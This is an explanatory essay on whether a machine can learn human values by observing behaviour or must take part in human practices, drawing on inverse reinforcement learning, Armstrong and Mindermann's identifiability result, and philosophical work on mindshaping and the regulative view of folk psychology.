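# Must a value learner take part in human practices, or can it learn values by observation?

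## What is the dispute, and why is watching behaviour not enough?

A value learner is a machine that infers what people value from evidence about them, so that it can act on those values. Engineers can train a machine to pursue almost any goal they can write down as a number, but people's actual goals are hard to write down. A robot that clears tables needs to know whose glass is still in use, how much breakage is tolerable and when to leave the diners alone. Nobody has a complete list of such things, so researchers have looked for ways to let the machine work them out from what people do and say.

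The dispute is over whether a machine can learn human values by observing people or must also take part in their practices. On one view, values are facts about people, and an observer with enough data could discover them, much as an astronomer learns about stars without visiting any. Some philosophers hold instead that people understand one another by taking part in a practice, in which they make commitments, ask for reasons and answer to shared norms, and that someone who only watches may miss part of what goes on. Apart from this philosophical disagreement, a result in computer science shows that behaviour alone, however much of it one sees, does not determine what a person values.

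### Inferring rewards from behaviour

The best-developed way of learning values by watching is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and the machine learns by trial and error to maximise its reward. In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine observes behaviour and infers the reward function that the behaviour was aimed at maximising. That function serves as a numerical proxy for values. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), though economists had been doing something very similar since the 1980s. Rawat and Rust (2026) compare the two literatures in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They find that the mathematics is closely related and rests on the same premise, that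 people choose so as to maximise expected reward given their beliefs.

Where that premise is roughly true, the method works at scale. Google Maps used 110 million trips to estimate what travellers care about in a route (traffic, distance, hills, safety, scenery), and recommendations based on those estimates improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. Rawat and Rust know of no larger published application. But commuting is an easy case, because people driving to work want to arrive and mostly know how to get there. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that implementations remain scarce for values in a broader sense.

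Ng and Russell recognised that a large set of reward functions makes the same behaviour optimal, a problem they called degeneracy. A reward of zero for everything is one of them, since all behaviour scores equally under it. The same problem affects the rewards that developers learn from human ratings to train chatbots. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), those ratings determine only the differences between rewards, and only for the kinds of answer that people compared.

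Some of this ambiguity is harmless, because doubling every reward doesn't change what a person prefers. Some of it goes away if the learner watches the same person in enough different surroundings. A worse kind appears once the learner stops assuming that people are good at getting what they want.

### Ana and the cake

On Monday Ana tells her friends that she is giving up sweets. The following Monday a colleague brings in a cake, and Ana eats a slice.

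Suppose a woman announced last week that she values her health, but she still eats cake. She may value her health and be weak-willed, in which case a machine meant to help her should keep the cake out of sight. She may instead value cake, not have meant what she said last week, and be willing to say so if asked. The machine should then cut her a slice. Or she may value cake but keep saying she values her health because it sounds respectable, in which case the machine should perhaps cut her a slice without mentioning it.

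The standard mathematical model of the weak-willed reading is hyperbolic discounting, in which a good *d* days away counts for 1/(1 + *kd*) of its full worth. Suppose that *k* is 1, that the cake is worth 4 to Ana, and that refusing it brings a benefit worth 10 three days later. A week beforehand, the cake counts for 4/8, or 0.5, and the benefit for 10/11, or about 0.9, so she sincerely plans to refuse. When the plate is in front of her, the cake counts for 4 and the benefit for 10/4, or 2.5, so she eats the cake even though her values have not changed.

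Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built this pattern into a learner. In their toy world, a walker sets out by the shortest path for a vegetarian cafe, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. A learner that assumes good choices plus random slips must treat the detour as a slip. Their learner also allows for walkers who discount hyperbolically without foreseeing it, walkers who foresee it and take a longer road to avoid the shop, and walkers with false beliefs about which places are open. After three outings, two ending in doughnuts and one at the cafe, the learner gave a probability of 0.59 that the walker preferred the cafe. Of 50 people who saw the same outings, 54 per cent agreed, with a margin of error of 7 points, so that figure is compatible with an even split. A further experiment gives better support. In it, 120 people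 who had already seen evidence that the walker liked the cafe rated temptation, whether the walker yielded to it or avoided it, as the best explanation of the route. People who had not seen that evidence more readily gave other explanations, for instance that the walker did not know about a nearer doughnut shop.

A machine can infer from behaviour that a walker is "weak-willed" because its designers gave it a short list of the ways in which people go wrong. The designers put hyperbolic discounting on that list, so the machine did not learn of it from the walker's steps.

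### Many pairs, one policy

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) worked out what happens to a learner that has no such list and must find out from behaviour both what people want and how they go wrong. The machine-learning conference NIPS accepted their paper, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, in 2018.

They split the person in two. One part is the reward function *R*. The other is the planner *p*, which is the rule, rational or not, by which a person turns values into actions. All of Ana's good sense goes into *p*, along with her biases and weakness of will. Apply *p* to *R* and the output is a policy π, a complete specification of what she does in every situation:

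*p*(*R*) = π

Any pair (*p*, *R*) that yields Ana's policy is compatible with her.

The observer in this argument knows the environment and all of Ana's policy π, including what she would do in situations that never come up. It can already predict her perfectly, so it would learn nothing from watching her further. It still has to divide π into a planner and a reward function, but any reward function is compatible with π. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof, which they call trivial, uses a planner *p* that turns every reward function into π. Pairing *p* with any reward function therefore produces π.

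Some compatible pairs are simple enough for anyone to write down. In a simplified version of Ana's life, she faces only two situations. When the talk is of sweets, she can vow to give them up or keep quiet. When there is a cake on the table, she can eat it or decline. Her policy is to vow and then to eat.

An indifferent planner outputs "vow, then eat" whatever the reward *R* is, so *R* could be zero everywhere. On this account, Ana values nothing and acts mechanically.

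A greedy planner picks, in each situation, the action with the highest immediate reward. If we pair it with a reward function that gives 1 for whatever Ana does and 0 for everything else, she gets 1 for vowing and 1 for eating. This Ana is perfectly rational. She wants both to make the vow and to break it, and she never acts out of weakness.

The signs can also be reversed. An anti-greedy planner picks the action with the lowest reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever Ana does and 0 for anything else. On this account, Ana hates making vows and hates cake, and she always chooses what she hates.

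The reversal works on sensible pairs too. Any planner *p* has a counterpart −*p* that flips the sign of the reward and then proceeds as *p* would, so −*p* applied to −*R* gives the same policy as *p* applied to *R*. If Ana in fact values health and is weak-willed, she behaves exactly as she would if she valued ill health and were correspondingly inept at pursuing it.

| Planner | Reward | Ana, on this account | A machine that served this reward would |
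|---|---|---|---|
| Weak-willed | Health | Wants to stop, gives in | Keep cake out of reach |
| Indifferent | Zero everywhere | Wants nothing | Have no reason to do anything |
| Greedy | 1 for each thing she does | Wants to vow and wants to eat | Encourage the vow, then serve the cake |
| Anti-greedy | −1 for each thing she does | Hates doing both | Stop her from doing either |
| Weak-willed, reversed | Ill health | Wants to be ill, bungles it | Set about making her ill |

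Armstrong and Mindermann also quantify the danger in terms of regret, which is the reward the best possible policy would have earned minus the reward the machine's own policy earns. They apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which shows that for any policy the machine adopts, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the greatest regret any policy could incur. Every reward function is compatible with Ana's behaviour, so the observer cannot rule that one out.

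### Why a preference for simple explanations does not help

Scientists routinely face underdetermination. Infinitely many curves fit any set of points, for example, and researchers choose a simple one. The paper's main finding is that this preference for simplicity, known as Occam's razor, does not rule out the indifferent planner, even though that planner looks contrived.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing. If a pair is compatible with Ana, a program that writes out *p* and *R* needs only one more instruction, "apply *p* to *R*", to produce her policy. So no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. A few extra lines turn a program for the policy into one for the indifferent pair ("whatever the reward, output π") or the greedy pair ("score 1 if the action matches π, otherwise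 0, and take the highest score"). The complexity of these degenerate pairs is therefore within a small constant of the minimum. The program for a reversed pair has two more minus signs than the program for the original, or two fewer.

The last step is to show that the sensible pair, the one people would recognise as a fair account of Ana, is well above the minimum. The paper conjectures that it is and gives reasons. A sensible pair has to specify how strong each human bias is in each setting, including why irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of a social security number, seem to sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also draw the line between value and error differently from one culture to the next, and the same person may draw it differently when the questions come in another order, so the policy alone does not seem to determine where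 the line falls. Philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple rule for drawing it and have not found one.

This is the weak point in the argument. A sensible pair may contain a great deal of information, but there may still be no shorter program that produces Ana's behaviour. If her brain contains something like aims and something like a planner, the shortest program for what she does might well include them, and the sensible pair would then be about as short as any. A parallel argument would also seem to count against physics, since one can always replace the laws of nature with a bare list of everything that happens, yet physicists still look for laws. In the reviews that NIPS published (2018), one referee called an early form of the complexity assumption strong and unjustified, though the reply persuaded that referee. The choice of programming language also matters, because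 a language made for the purpose could express the sensible pair as a single symbol. Rohin Shah, introducing Armstrong's shorter account of the result, points out that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity, and only suggests that the simplicity measures used in practical machine learning would fail too.

The reversed pair survives all of these objections. Even if the sensible pair is the shortest, its opposite is only two minus signs longer. Under the usual rule, each extra bit halves a hypothesis's weight, so the opposite keeps a fixed share of the probability that no later observation can reduce. Armstrong explains in *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* why this should worry the designer of a value learner more than it worries a physicist. An engineer can build a sound bridge with either of two theories of gravity that make identical predictions, but a machine that acts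 on the wrong theory of Ana's values ruins her health, even if that theory makes the same predictions as the right one.

### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a value learner needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about how behaviour relates to values and cannot be established from behaviour alone. They present this as a case of David Hume's point that one cannot derive what ought to be from what is. One such assumption, which most work in inverse reinforcement learning makes, is that people choose what is best for them, apart from random slips. Another is that people regret what they say they regret.

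How much an observer can learn about someone's preferences from their behaviour depends on what it assumes about how they act. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers an observer that watches someone still learning to act well, and assumes only that their shortfall from the best behaviour shrinks, on average, over time. The observer can then work out the person's preferred action in each situation, but in general nothing more about their preferences. It might discover that Ana prefers declining the cake to eating it, but not whether she would rather have a biscuit than a second slice. With the stronger assumption that people take better actions with predictably higher probability, the observer can estimate the whole reward function.

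Stronger assumptions are also easier to get wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observe that a full account of how human preferences relate to human behaviour would settle many of the main questions of cognitive science, so every model in use is partly wrong. Their *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) shows that very mild errors in the model of behaviour can produce very large errors in the inferred reward.

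Another way is to learn the link between behaviour and values from examples in which the values are already known. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) trained a network on behaviour paired with its true reward. On simulated robot-arm tasks, the network could recover the goal even from very poor demonstrations, as accurately as the demonstrations allowed. No one had to write down a planner, but the method still relies on a normative assumption, which is now in the labels. To use it on Ana, somebody would need examples of many people who behave as she does, and would have to label each person's real values correctly.

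Looking inside a person's head is not enough to identify her motives either. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player who calls a bet. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that her hand is stronger. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by letting him win and think, based on his confident manner, that her hand is weaker. These opposite motives lead to the same call. If she were a computer program, reading the code would tell them apart, provided that the quantity labelled "probability of winning" represented what its label suggests, but a brain has no such labels.

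Still, the missing assumption might be small. In *normative assumptions need not be complex*, Armstrong shows that a short rule can single out a very complicated reward function. His example is a rule that searches an agent's code for one component that scores outcomes and another that acts on the scores, then reports those scores. The rule works for a large class of artificial agents, but it would find nothing in a human brain. Armstrong is still looking for a version that works on humans.

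### What the result leaves open

The theorem sets no limit on prediction, since its observer predicts Ana perfectly from the start. Nor does it show that inverse reinforcement learning fails in practice, and the Google Maps case shows that the method can succeed when people's aims are plain and they are reasonably competent. As another of the NIPS referees complained, the theorem contains no evidence about human beings. It shows that knowing someone's values requires a premise from somewhere other than behaviour, which doesn't make values unknowable.

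The theorem gives participants no advantage over observers. Ana's policy covers everything she would do if someone questioned her, teased her or took her plate away. A participant who treats all of this as more behaviour ends up with the same π as the observer, and the same many pairs fit it. Even asking her relies on an assumption, because people sometimes lie or mislead, as Armstrong notes in *Normative assumptions*. If taking part does help, it must do so in some other way, perhaps by supplying the assumptions or by changing what there is to find out.

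### Grades of participation

A learner can relate to the people it learns from in at least five ways, so the terms "observer" and "participant" are too coarse for this question.

- Watching behaviour. The learner sees Ana eat the slice, and sees what she buys on the way home. Inverse reinforcement learning in its usual form belongs here.
- Listening in on talk. It also hears the vow, and hears what her friends say about the cake when she has left the room. It is an overhearer, someone who hears a conversation but cannot take part in it.
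- Asking questions. It can put it to Ana directly: did you mean what you said last Monday?
- Acting among people. It shares the office. It can set out fruit beside the cake, or take the last slice, and see how everyone responds.
- Being accountable to people. It has promised Ana to keep sweets out of the kitchen. When it fails, she can demand an explanation, and her reproach counts against it under a norm that they both recognise.

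Each position usually includes the earlier ones, but the steps between them are unequal. Even asking a question changes the situation the learner is studying. Accountability adds something different in kind, because others can now judge the learner's own conduct.

### Two claims about what an observer misses

The view that watching is not enough can mean two things, and the arguments for one do not carry over to the other.

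The epistemic claim is that people have values, but an observer lacks the evidence to identify them. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) contains a proof of a claim of this sort. The proof uses two possible worlds that generate exactly the same kind of record for an observer, though the right action is *a*₀ in one and *a*₁ in the other. For example, Ana might value health but be weak-willed in the first world, and value cake but say what sounds respectable in the second. Any method the observer applies to the record has the same probabilities of picking *a*₀ and *a*₁ in both worlds. Those probabilities cannot add up to more than one, so in at least one world the method is right no more than half the time, even with a longer record of the same kind.

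The proof leaves three ways to tell the two worlds apart: a reliable declaration from Ana, an intervention, or a justified reason to think that one of the worlds is impossible. The first two belong to higher grades of participation. The third does not, because an observer with such a reason could use it without speaking to anyone. So the epistemic claim, if true, may hold only for observers who start without good grounds for ruling out either world.

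The constitutive claim is that the practice of holding one another to account partly settles what people value. Suppose a friend says to Ana, "I thought you'd given those up." She might answer that she had, that she is annoyed with herself, and that he should stop her next time. Or she might laugh and say that life is short. On the epistemic view, her answer reveals what she already valued. On the constitutive view, there may have been no fact about whether the slice was a lapse or a change of mind until she answered. If she gives the first answer, she takes on a commitment that her friend can criticise her for failing to honour. That commitment is part of what makes it true that she values her health, and no evidence from before the conversation could have contained it.

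The constitutive claim, that the people in a practice determine what its values are, is easily confused with two other positions. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) objects to reading preferences off behaviour, partly because people construct their preferences. But a person might do that alone, without answering to anyone. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong holds that having preferences is not a fact about a creature but depends on an interpretation that someone chooses to adopt. A commenter replied that preferring a happy life to one of agony is objective, just as one thing can be hotter than another even though the choice of thermometer scale is arbitrary. Whoever is right, Armstrong's interpreter could work from outside the practice.

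The claim is also weaker than it may look as an argument about machines. It implies that somebody has to take part, but leaves open whether that must be the value learner. If Ana and her friend settle the matter between them, someone listening at the next table can still learn what they decided.

People routinely do what the theorem rules out for a learner without assumptions. They tell lapses from changes of heart, and they largely agree with one another. Armstrong notes in *normative assumptions regret* that almost everyone regards the pull of irrelevant numbers on prices as a bias rather than something people value. Yet the theorem applies to human observers as much as to artificial ones, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. Armstrong guesses that evolution supplied them, in the form of an "empathy machine" with which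 people model others on themselves. That is probably part of the answer, but it fits less well with a 1984 study that he and Mindermann cite, in which Joan Miller found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. At least some of the assumptions therefore seem to come from growing up among particular people, perhaps through mindshaping, in which imitation, teaching and norms make minds more alike and easier to interpret. It remains unclear exactly where people get these assumptions, and whether a machine could get them without growing up in the same way.

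## Do people understand one another by taking part in a shared practice?

Philosophers and psychologists usually say that people understand one another by mindreading, which means working out another person's beliefs, desires and intentions. Some researchers think people do this with a rough theory of how minds work, and others think people imagine themselves in the other person's place. On both accounts, someone trying to understand another person is a kind of amateur scientist studying that person's mind.

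McGeer (2015), in *Mind-making practices*, calls this the standard view and rejects it. She defends the regulative view, that attributing beliefs and desires to people both describes and regulates them, and she thinks regulating comes first. People learn shared norms about what to believe on given evidence, what to want, and how to act on those beliefs and desires. They hold themselves and one another to these norms. They can understand one another largely because they all try to be intelligible by these norms.

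### Chess and the late colleague

McGeer uses chess as a model. Someone can tell a beginner the rules, but learning to play takes practice and a lot of correction from other players. This skill brings a kind of understanding. An experienced player sees that her opponent is preparing an attack, while an untrained onlooker sees only that he moved a bishop. McGeer calls this a practice-dependent epistemic gain. It is mutual, because the opponent can read her in the same way, and it breaks down if either of them stops playing by the rules. If he moves a rook diagonally, she assumes that one of them has made a mistake and sorts it out with him, instead of trying to work out what strange rules he is following.

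People treat one another in much the same way outside chess. When a colleague professes a belief that all the evidence contradicts, others tend to ask how he can believe such a thing. They expect him to explain himself, whereas a scientist whose prediction failed would revise the theory. In *The Folk Psychological Spiral*, Andrews (2015) gives the example of arriving late to a meeting and blaming the traffic. Her colleagues may accept the excuse, but they will now expect her to allow for traffic next time, and her explanation entitles them to demand it.

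An obvious difficulty is that people also understand creatures that follow no human norms. Anyone can see that a squirrel runs up a tree because it is afraid of the dog. McGeer replies that any animal flexible enough to survive must act more or less sensibly on its information and needs, so people can predict it by asking what it would be sensible to do. The squirrel complies with norms of rationality without knowing they exist. In *The self-regulating mind* (2002), McGeer and Philip Pettit argue that human beings not only comply with such constraints but can also represent them as constraints and try to satisfy them. For example, Ana can notice that she believes the cake is low in sugar only because she would like it to be, and treat that as a reason to doubt the belief.

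The norms are not necessarily good. McGeer mentions norms about gender and race that harm a community, and she expects people to argue about what the norms should be as well as who has broken them.

### What "I want to stop" undertakes

McGeer also gives an account of values, which moral philosophers often distinguish from mere desires. She suggests that values are the desires people think they ought to have and try to regulate themselves by. These need not be their strongest desires. When Ana is offered cake, she may want it more than she wants to be healthy, but she still values health if she thinks she ought to want it and tries to act accordingly.

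This proposal helps a value learner decide which evidence matters most, namely how Ana responds when her conduct conflicts with her judgement. The proposal is itself a normative assumption, but an observer could adopt it as easily as a participant.

If McGeer is right, Ana both reports a desire and makes a commitment when she tells her friends "I want to stop eating sweets". Pettit distinguishes several ways of speaking for oneself by the excuses each leaves open, according to a review of his book *The Birth of Ethics* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. If Ana only reports that she wants to stop and then eats some, she can say that she misread her own mind or has since changed it. She gives up the first excuse if she avows the desire, and both if she pledges to stop. Pettit thinks people accept these restrictions because staking their reputations makes others more willing to rely on them.

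Her friends then hold her to what she said. McGeer, in *The Moral Development of First-Person Authority*, argues that they have good reason to, because people could hardly deal with one another if what they said about themselves didn't constrain what they did next. Ana learns to hold herself to it too. If a friend challenges her over the slice, she can bring her words and deeds back into line by leaving the rest of the cake alone or by taking back the vow. She can also apologise or offer an excuse. A single lapse does not show that she was wrong about what she wanted. McGeer's test is whether she is able and disposed to put things right when somebody points out the mismatch.

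A person doesn't have to keep a commitment by willpower. *First-person Folk Psychology* (de Bruin, 2016) considers a smoker who keeps concluding that he should stop and keeps smoking. His partner advises him to find out what triggers his smoking, such as stress or the company of other smokers, and to tell his friends not to give him cigarettes. The philosopher Richard Moran regards this as a retreat from rational self-government, because the smoker is managing himself as he might manage someone else. McGeer considers it an ordinary part of self-regulation. If she is right, people need to observe themselves from the outside to keep their own commitments, so even people taking part in the shared practice she describes are observers some of the time.

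Some evidence suggests that people make their self-descriptions come true. In *The Complementarity of Mindshaping and Mindreading*, Peters cites studies in which people wrongly attributed decisions or desires to themselves, without realizing it, and later acted in accordance with them. Other people's expectations can have a similar effect. Lee Jussim's review of research on self-fulfilling prophecies found that they are real and sometimes powerful, but often modest and short-lived. So Ana's announcement, and her friends' belief in it, probably make her somewhat more likely to stop, but as in the smoker's case, that is often not enough.

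### Why a question can make up someone's mind

Suppose a friend asks Ana whether she still wants to give up sweets. McGeer thinks that Ana would usually answer by considering what she ought to want, rather than by looking inward, finding a desire and reporting it. She would think about sugar, her last visit to the doctor, how much she enjoys cake and how she felt after the previous slice. In answering, she would commit herself to wanting what she had concluded she ought to want.

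Philosophers call the underlying phenomenon transparency, and it is easiest to see with beliefs. When someone asks Ana whether she believes the shop is open, she considers what day it is and when the shop closes, rather than searching her mind for a belief. As Moran puts it, she treats the question of what she believes as equivalent to the question of what is true. Often she has never considered the matter, or last considered it when things were different, so the question leads her to form a belief for the first time or form it again.

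Moran also imagines a woman who perceives all her own mental states without error but has no influence over any of them. She would know her mind as a telepath might, but what she thought and wanted would not be up to her. She would therefore lack something ordinary people have, which McGeer calls maker's knowledge. Ana can speak with authority about her intention to stop because she forms and maintains it.

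Peter Carruthers, whose account de Bruin sets against Moran's, holds that people interpret themselves with the same mindreading mechanism they use on others, but with more evidence, such as inner speech and bodily sensations. He points to experiments in which people confidently give false explanations of their own behaviour. If he is right, Ana's answer is the same kind of interpretation as her friend's, but better informed. Moran replies that her authority does not depend on accuracy. The two positions are easier to combine than they look, because Ana may be wrong about why she took the slice and still be the person who decides whether the vow stands.

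Questions about feelings fit McGeer's picture less well. She allows that someone asked whether they still feel low may check how their body feels as well as reflect on their situation. Wanting to stop eating sweets is a mixed case, partly a judgement about what would be good and partly a craving or the lack of one. A friend's question can help someone settle the judgement but is unlikely to change the craving much.

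### Zawidzki's argument from holism

Tadeusz Zawidzki arrives at a similar view by asking how mindreading could work. A man who raises his hand in the street may be greeting a friend, hailing a taxi or calling a waiter, depending on what else he believes and wants, and an onlooker has to infer those beliefs and desires from equally ambiguous evidence. Philosophers call this dependence of each attitude on the others holism. It also makes behavior hard to predict from attitudes. Someone who knows that Ana wants to be healthy can't predict whether she will eat the cake without also knowing what she believes about cake and what else she wants.

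In his June 2026 keynote lecture, *What Is Mindshaping?*, Zawidzki concludes that any finite set of behaviours and circumstances is compatible with infinitely many possible thoughts. Armstrong and Mindermann reached a similar result when they asked what a complete record of behaviour could establish. Zawidzki's question is more practical. He asks how people with very little evidence, and perhaps a second to think, reach any answer in time for it to be useful.

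His solution is mindshaping, which makes people more alike. From birth, people imitate one another closely, teach one another, learn and enforce norms, and tell stories about themselves that they try to live up to. When two people meet over a cake in an office, both have already learned that the cake is for sharing, that refusing a slice is not an insult, and that a slice counts as a lapse for someone who has sworn off sweets. Neither has to consider the countless other things a slice of cake could mean, because the other person has probably learned to find the same facts relevant and the same outcomes desirable.

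Zawidzki developed the idea in his 2013 book *Mindshaping*. According to Huebner's (2013) review, also titled *Mindshaping*, Zawidzki argues that human beings became better at predicting one another because the people they were predicting became easier to interpret, and that they did not first need a more powerful theory of mind. Interpreting simple goals does not even require mindshaping. Young infants treat hands, teddy bears and boxes as agents that take the most efficient route to their goals, and this assumption is enough to make sense of someone reaching for a cup. But it reveals little about what a person thinks about democracy, because so many beliefs could lead to the same conduct. An interpreter could use herself as a model in such cases, but this would be reliable only if other people resembled her, and mindshaping makes people more alike. This helps to fill a gap in Armstrong's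 guess that evolution gave people an "empathy machine", because such a machine would go wrong wherever upbringing had made people different.

Likeness among people is not enough for a value learner to determine what anyone values, because an observer with no assumptions could reverse the signs of a whole office's values as easily as Ana's. Ana's colleagues avoid this problem because each of them starts from her own case, but a machine has no such starting point unless somebody supplies one. Once it has one, likeness should help an outsider as well as an insider, since what it learns about one member of a uniform population will tend to hold for the next. Mindshaping therefore makes people easier to understand for any observer with such a starting point, whether or not that observer took part in the shaping.

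### The argument for joining

McGeer and Zawidzki are writing about human beings. Concluding from their views that a value learner must take part in human practices requires something like the following argument.

1. Any run of behaviour fits indefinitely many combinations of beliefs, desires and values.
2. People manage to understand one another all the same, because shared norms have made them alike and because they keep themselves intelligible by following those norms.
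3. What a person values depends partly on what she avows, what others hold her to, and how she regulates herself in response.
4. Only someone who takes part in a practice can know what that practice makes true. *(This premise moves from how attributions become true to who can know them.)*
5. A value learner has to know what people value.
6. So a value learner has to take part in the practice.

Premise 3 is a version of the constitutive claim. Premise 4 turns it into a claim about knowledge and is false as stated, because outsiders can often know facts that depend on what participants do. Two chess players make it true that White has won, and everybody in the audience who knows the game can see it. Two people make a contract, and their lawyers know its terms.

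McGeer's chess example supports a weaker claim than premise 4. A spectator who has never learned chess can't tell who is winning, and people normally learn it by playing. So one might replace premise 4 with the claim that only someone who has acquired the skill by taking part can recognise what the practice makes true. This is a claim about learning that experience could disprove. It also yields a weaker conclusion, that the value learner must have taken part at some time but could observe without taking part once it had the skill.

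McGeer offers evidence that understanding people depends on sharing a practice with them. People have more trouble understanding those from distant cultures, whose nods and bows they misread. She also notes that non-autistic people have as much trouble understanding autistic people as autistic people have understanding them, which a mindreading deficit in autistic people alone would not easily explain. Both observations fit her view, but familiarity alone might also explain them. Someone who had watched a foreign town for ten years without speaking to anyone might also learn to read the bows correctly.

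### Is mindreading really intractable?

In *Could mindshaping be the bedrock of human social cognition?* (Cognition and Culture), Pierre Jacob disputes the argument's first step. He grants that any behaviour is compatible with indefinitely many beliefs and desires, but denies that a mindreader has to rule all of them out.

His example is a standard test for children. Sally, a puppet, puts a marble in a basket and leaves. While she is away, another puppet, Anne, moves it to a box. The children are asked where Sally will look when she comes back. The accepted answer is the basket, where she wrongly believes the marble to be. Zawidzki points out that the story leaves other possibilities open, for instance that someone told Sally about the move. He suggests that a child who had really mastered the concept of belief ought to hesitate, and perhaps look for more evidence. Jacob thinks this sets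 the standard far too high. A person with good eyesight is entitled to believe what she sees, even if she has never thought about how reliable her eyes are, and scientists don't have to refute philosophical scepticism before they accept a hypothesis. In the same way, a child may be entitled to believe that Sally will look in the basket without having considered the alternatives, let alone ruled them out.

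Jacob is probably right about what justifies such beliefs. People are entitled to believe what they see because eyesight is reliable, and the child's quick guess about Sally would need to be reliable too. But Zawidzki can reply that mindshaping makes it reliable, since the guess works when the people the child meets treat marbles and baskets as the child does. The dispute is then about what makes mindreading reliable, rather than whether it is possible at all. Jacob's point is encouraging for a value learner, because it suggests that the learner could act on a default interpretation of Ana without ruling out every rival, as long as the default came from a reliable source.

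### Does shaping come before reading?

Peters accepts that people shape one another's minds, but he argues that shaping and mindreading depend on each other. He rejects the claim that shaping is primary and that the dependence runs only from mindreading to shaping.

Peters begins with Zawidzki's claim that people need mindshaping to narrow the range of interpretations. Stereotypes can narrow it too, and Peters cites Jussim's evidence that many stereotypes are accurate because people notice how common a trait is in a group, and seldom because the stereotype is self-fulfilling. This shows that an interpreter can use regularities she didn't help create, but it is weaker evidence about where those regularities come from. If most people in an office share their cake, that may be because their parents taught them to, and Zawidzki would count the teaching as mindshaping. Peters is considering only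 mindshaping that works through attributing beliefs and desires.

A second argument is that attributing a desire to someone means believing she has it, and people can't decide to believe something. They need evidence that Ana wants to stop. A defender of the regulative view might answer that the evidence concerns only what Ana has said and what her words commit her to under the shared norms, so nobody has to detect an existing mental state. Peters replies that her friends also listen for signs of doubt. If she announced the vow in a tone that showed she was joking or unconvinced, they wouldn't treat her as bound by it. So holding someone to her word seems to involve some mindreading from the start.

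Peters also argues that shaping works best when the speaker sincerely believes what they say. In a 1975 experiment by Richard Miller and colleagues, some children were repeatedly told that they ought to be tidy, and others that they were tidy. Littering fell sharply and stayed low among the children told that they were tidy. Among those told that they ought to be, it fell moderately and then returned to the control group's level. Research in schools suggests that teachers' expectations influence pupils mainly when the teachers are certain of them. Peters infers that shaping has a strong effect only if the speaker is convinced and the hearer detects the conviction, and that both require mindreading.

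The classroom research supports him better than the littering experiment does. That experiment compared two messages, and it does not show that the children were judging how sincerely the adults believed what they said. A supporter of the regulative view could claim it as evidence that describing people is a good way to regulate them. But Zawidzki himself recognises the underlying difficulty, which is to explain how people can shape each other to meet expectations unless they can already read each other reliably. He calls this bootstrapping, and in the 2026 keynote he names it as the main challenge to his hypothesis. Huebner suggests that the process could have begun with simple rewards and punishments, which shape the behaviour of many animals and require little insight into anyone's mind. Mindreading and language could then have developed in small steps alongside more elaborate kinds of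 shaping.

If Peters is right, premise 3 holds only in a modest form. Ana's vow and her friends' reproaches help make it true that she values her health, but her friends were also responding to something that was there when she made the vow, and an observer could look for that too.

### Learning together, reading alone

Apperly, Devine and Butterfill (2026) propose in *Mindreading as asynchronous coordination* that people learn to read minds by interacting, and can then do so by themselves. This is directly relevant to the weaker version of premise 4.

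Apperly and his co-authors start from the problems that mindreaders never have enough evidence and that the people they interpret are not fully rational. Suppose Ana's choices contradict each other. A mindreader has to decide which of them shows what she really wants and which was a mistake, and no principle of rationality settles this. Armstrong and Mindermann posed the same problem for machines. Apperly and his co-authors think people handle it by relying on standards they share with those around them. A good attribution is, roughly, the one that a group including Ana would agree on if they had time to talk it over. A good mindreader can predict what the group would agree on without holding the discussion.

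The process has three steps. First, general knowledge excludes most of the possibilities. Anna Karenina, for example, cannot have had opinions about smartphones. Next, a few candidates come to mind, and which ones do depends on the mindreader's history of dealing with other people. Finally, she picks the one that seems most appropriate in the circumstances. In conversation, people fall into using the same words and grammar as their partners. The paper builds on this finding with the hypothesis that some of the alignment outlasts the conversation. That would explain how someone lying awake in the dark can make a sensible guess about why a friend has not called. The coordination is asynchronous because the people she is coordinating with are not there.

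Measuring success by agreement is risky, because a whole office could agree that Ana is a hypocrite and be wrong about her. Apperly and his co-authors reduce this risk by counting Ana among those who have to agree, but hers is not the only view that counts.

Their account implies that different groups should favour different interpretations of the same scene, and there is some evidence that they do. In a 2024 study by Elaine Yeung, adults looked at a picture of a man with his daughter and chose the description that fitted him best. In one group of young adults, who were given no context, 60 per cent said he was focused on what she was saying and 20 per cent said he was worried about news he had to give her. In another group, who had read that he was about to tell her he was divorcing her mother, 80 per cent said he was worried. Each group had only 20 people, so the exact figures are unreliable.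 A further study found that adults in their fifties, given no context, more often saw the father as angry.

Apperly and colleagues report a larger test by Lee and colleagues (2025). In most tests of mindreading, the correct answer is the researchers' judgement or a majority vote. Lee's team instead asked young adults from varied backgrounds to write stories about social situations that mattered to them, and let each author decide what the people in the story were thinking. Then 2,612 adolescents and adults answered questions about nine of the stories. They did better on a story when they resembled its author in demographic characteristics and in neurodiversity traits, including autistic ones, though this resemblance mattered least for the best mindreaders.

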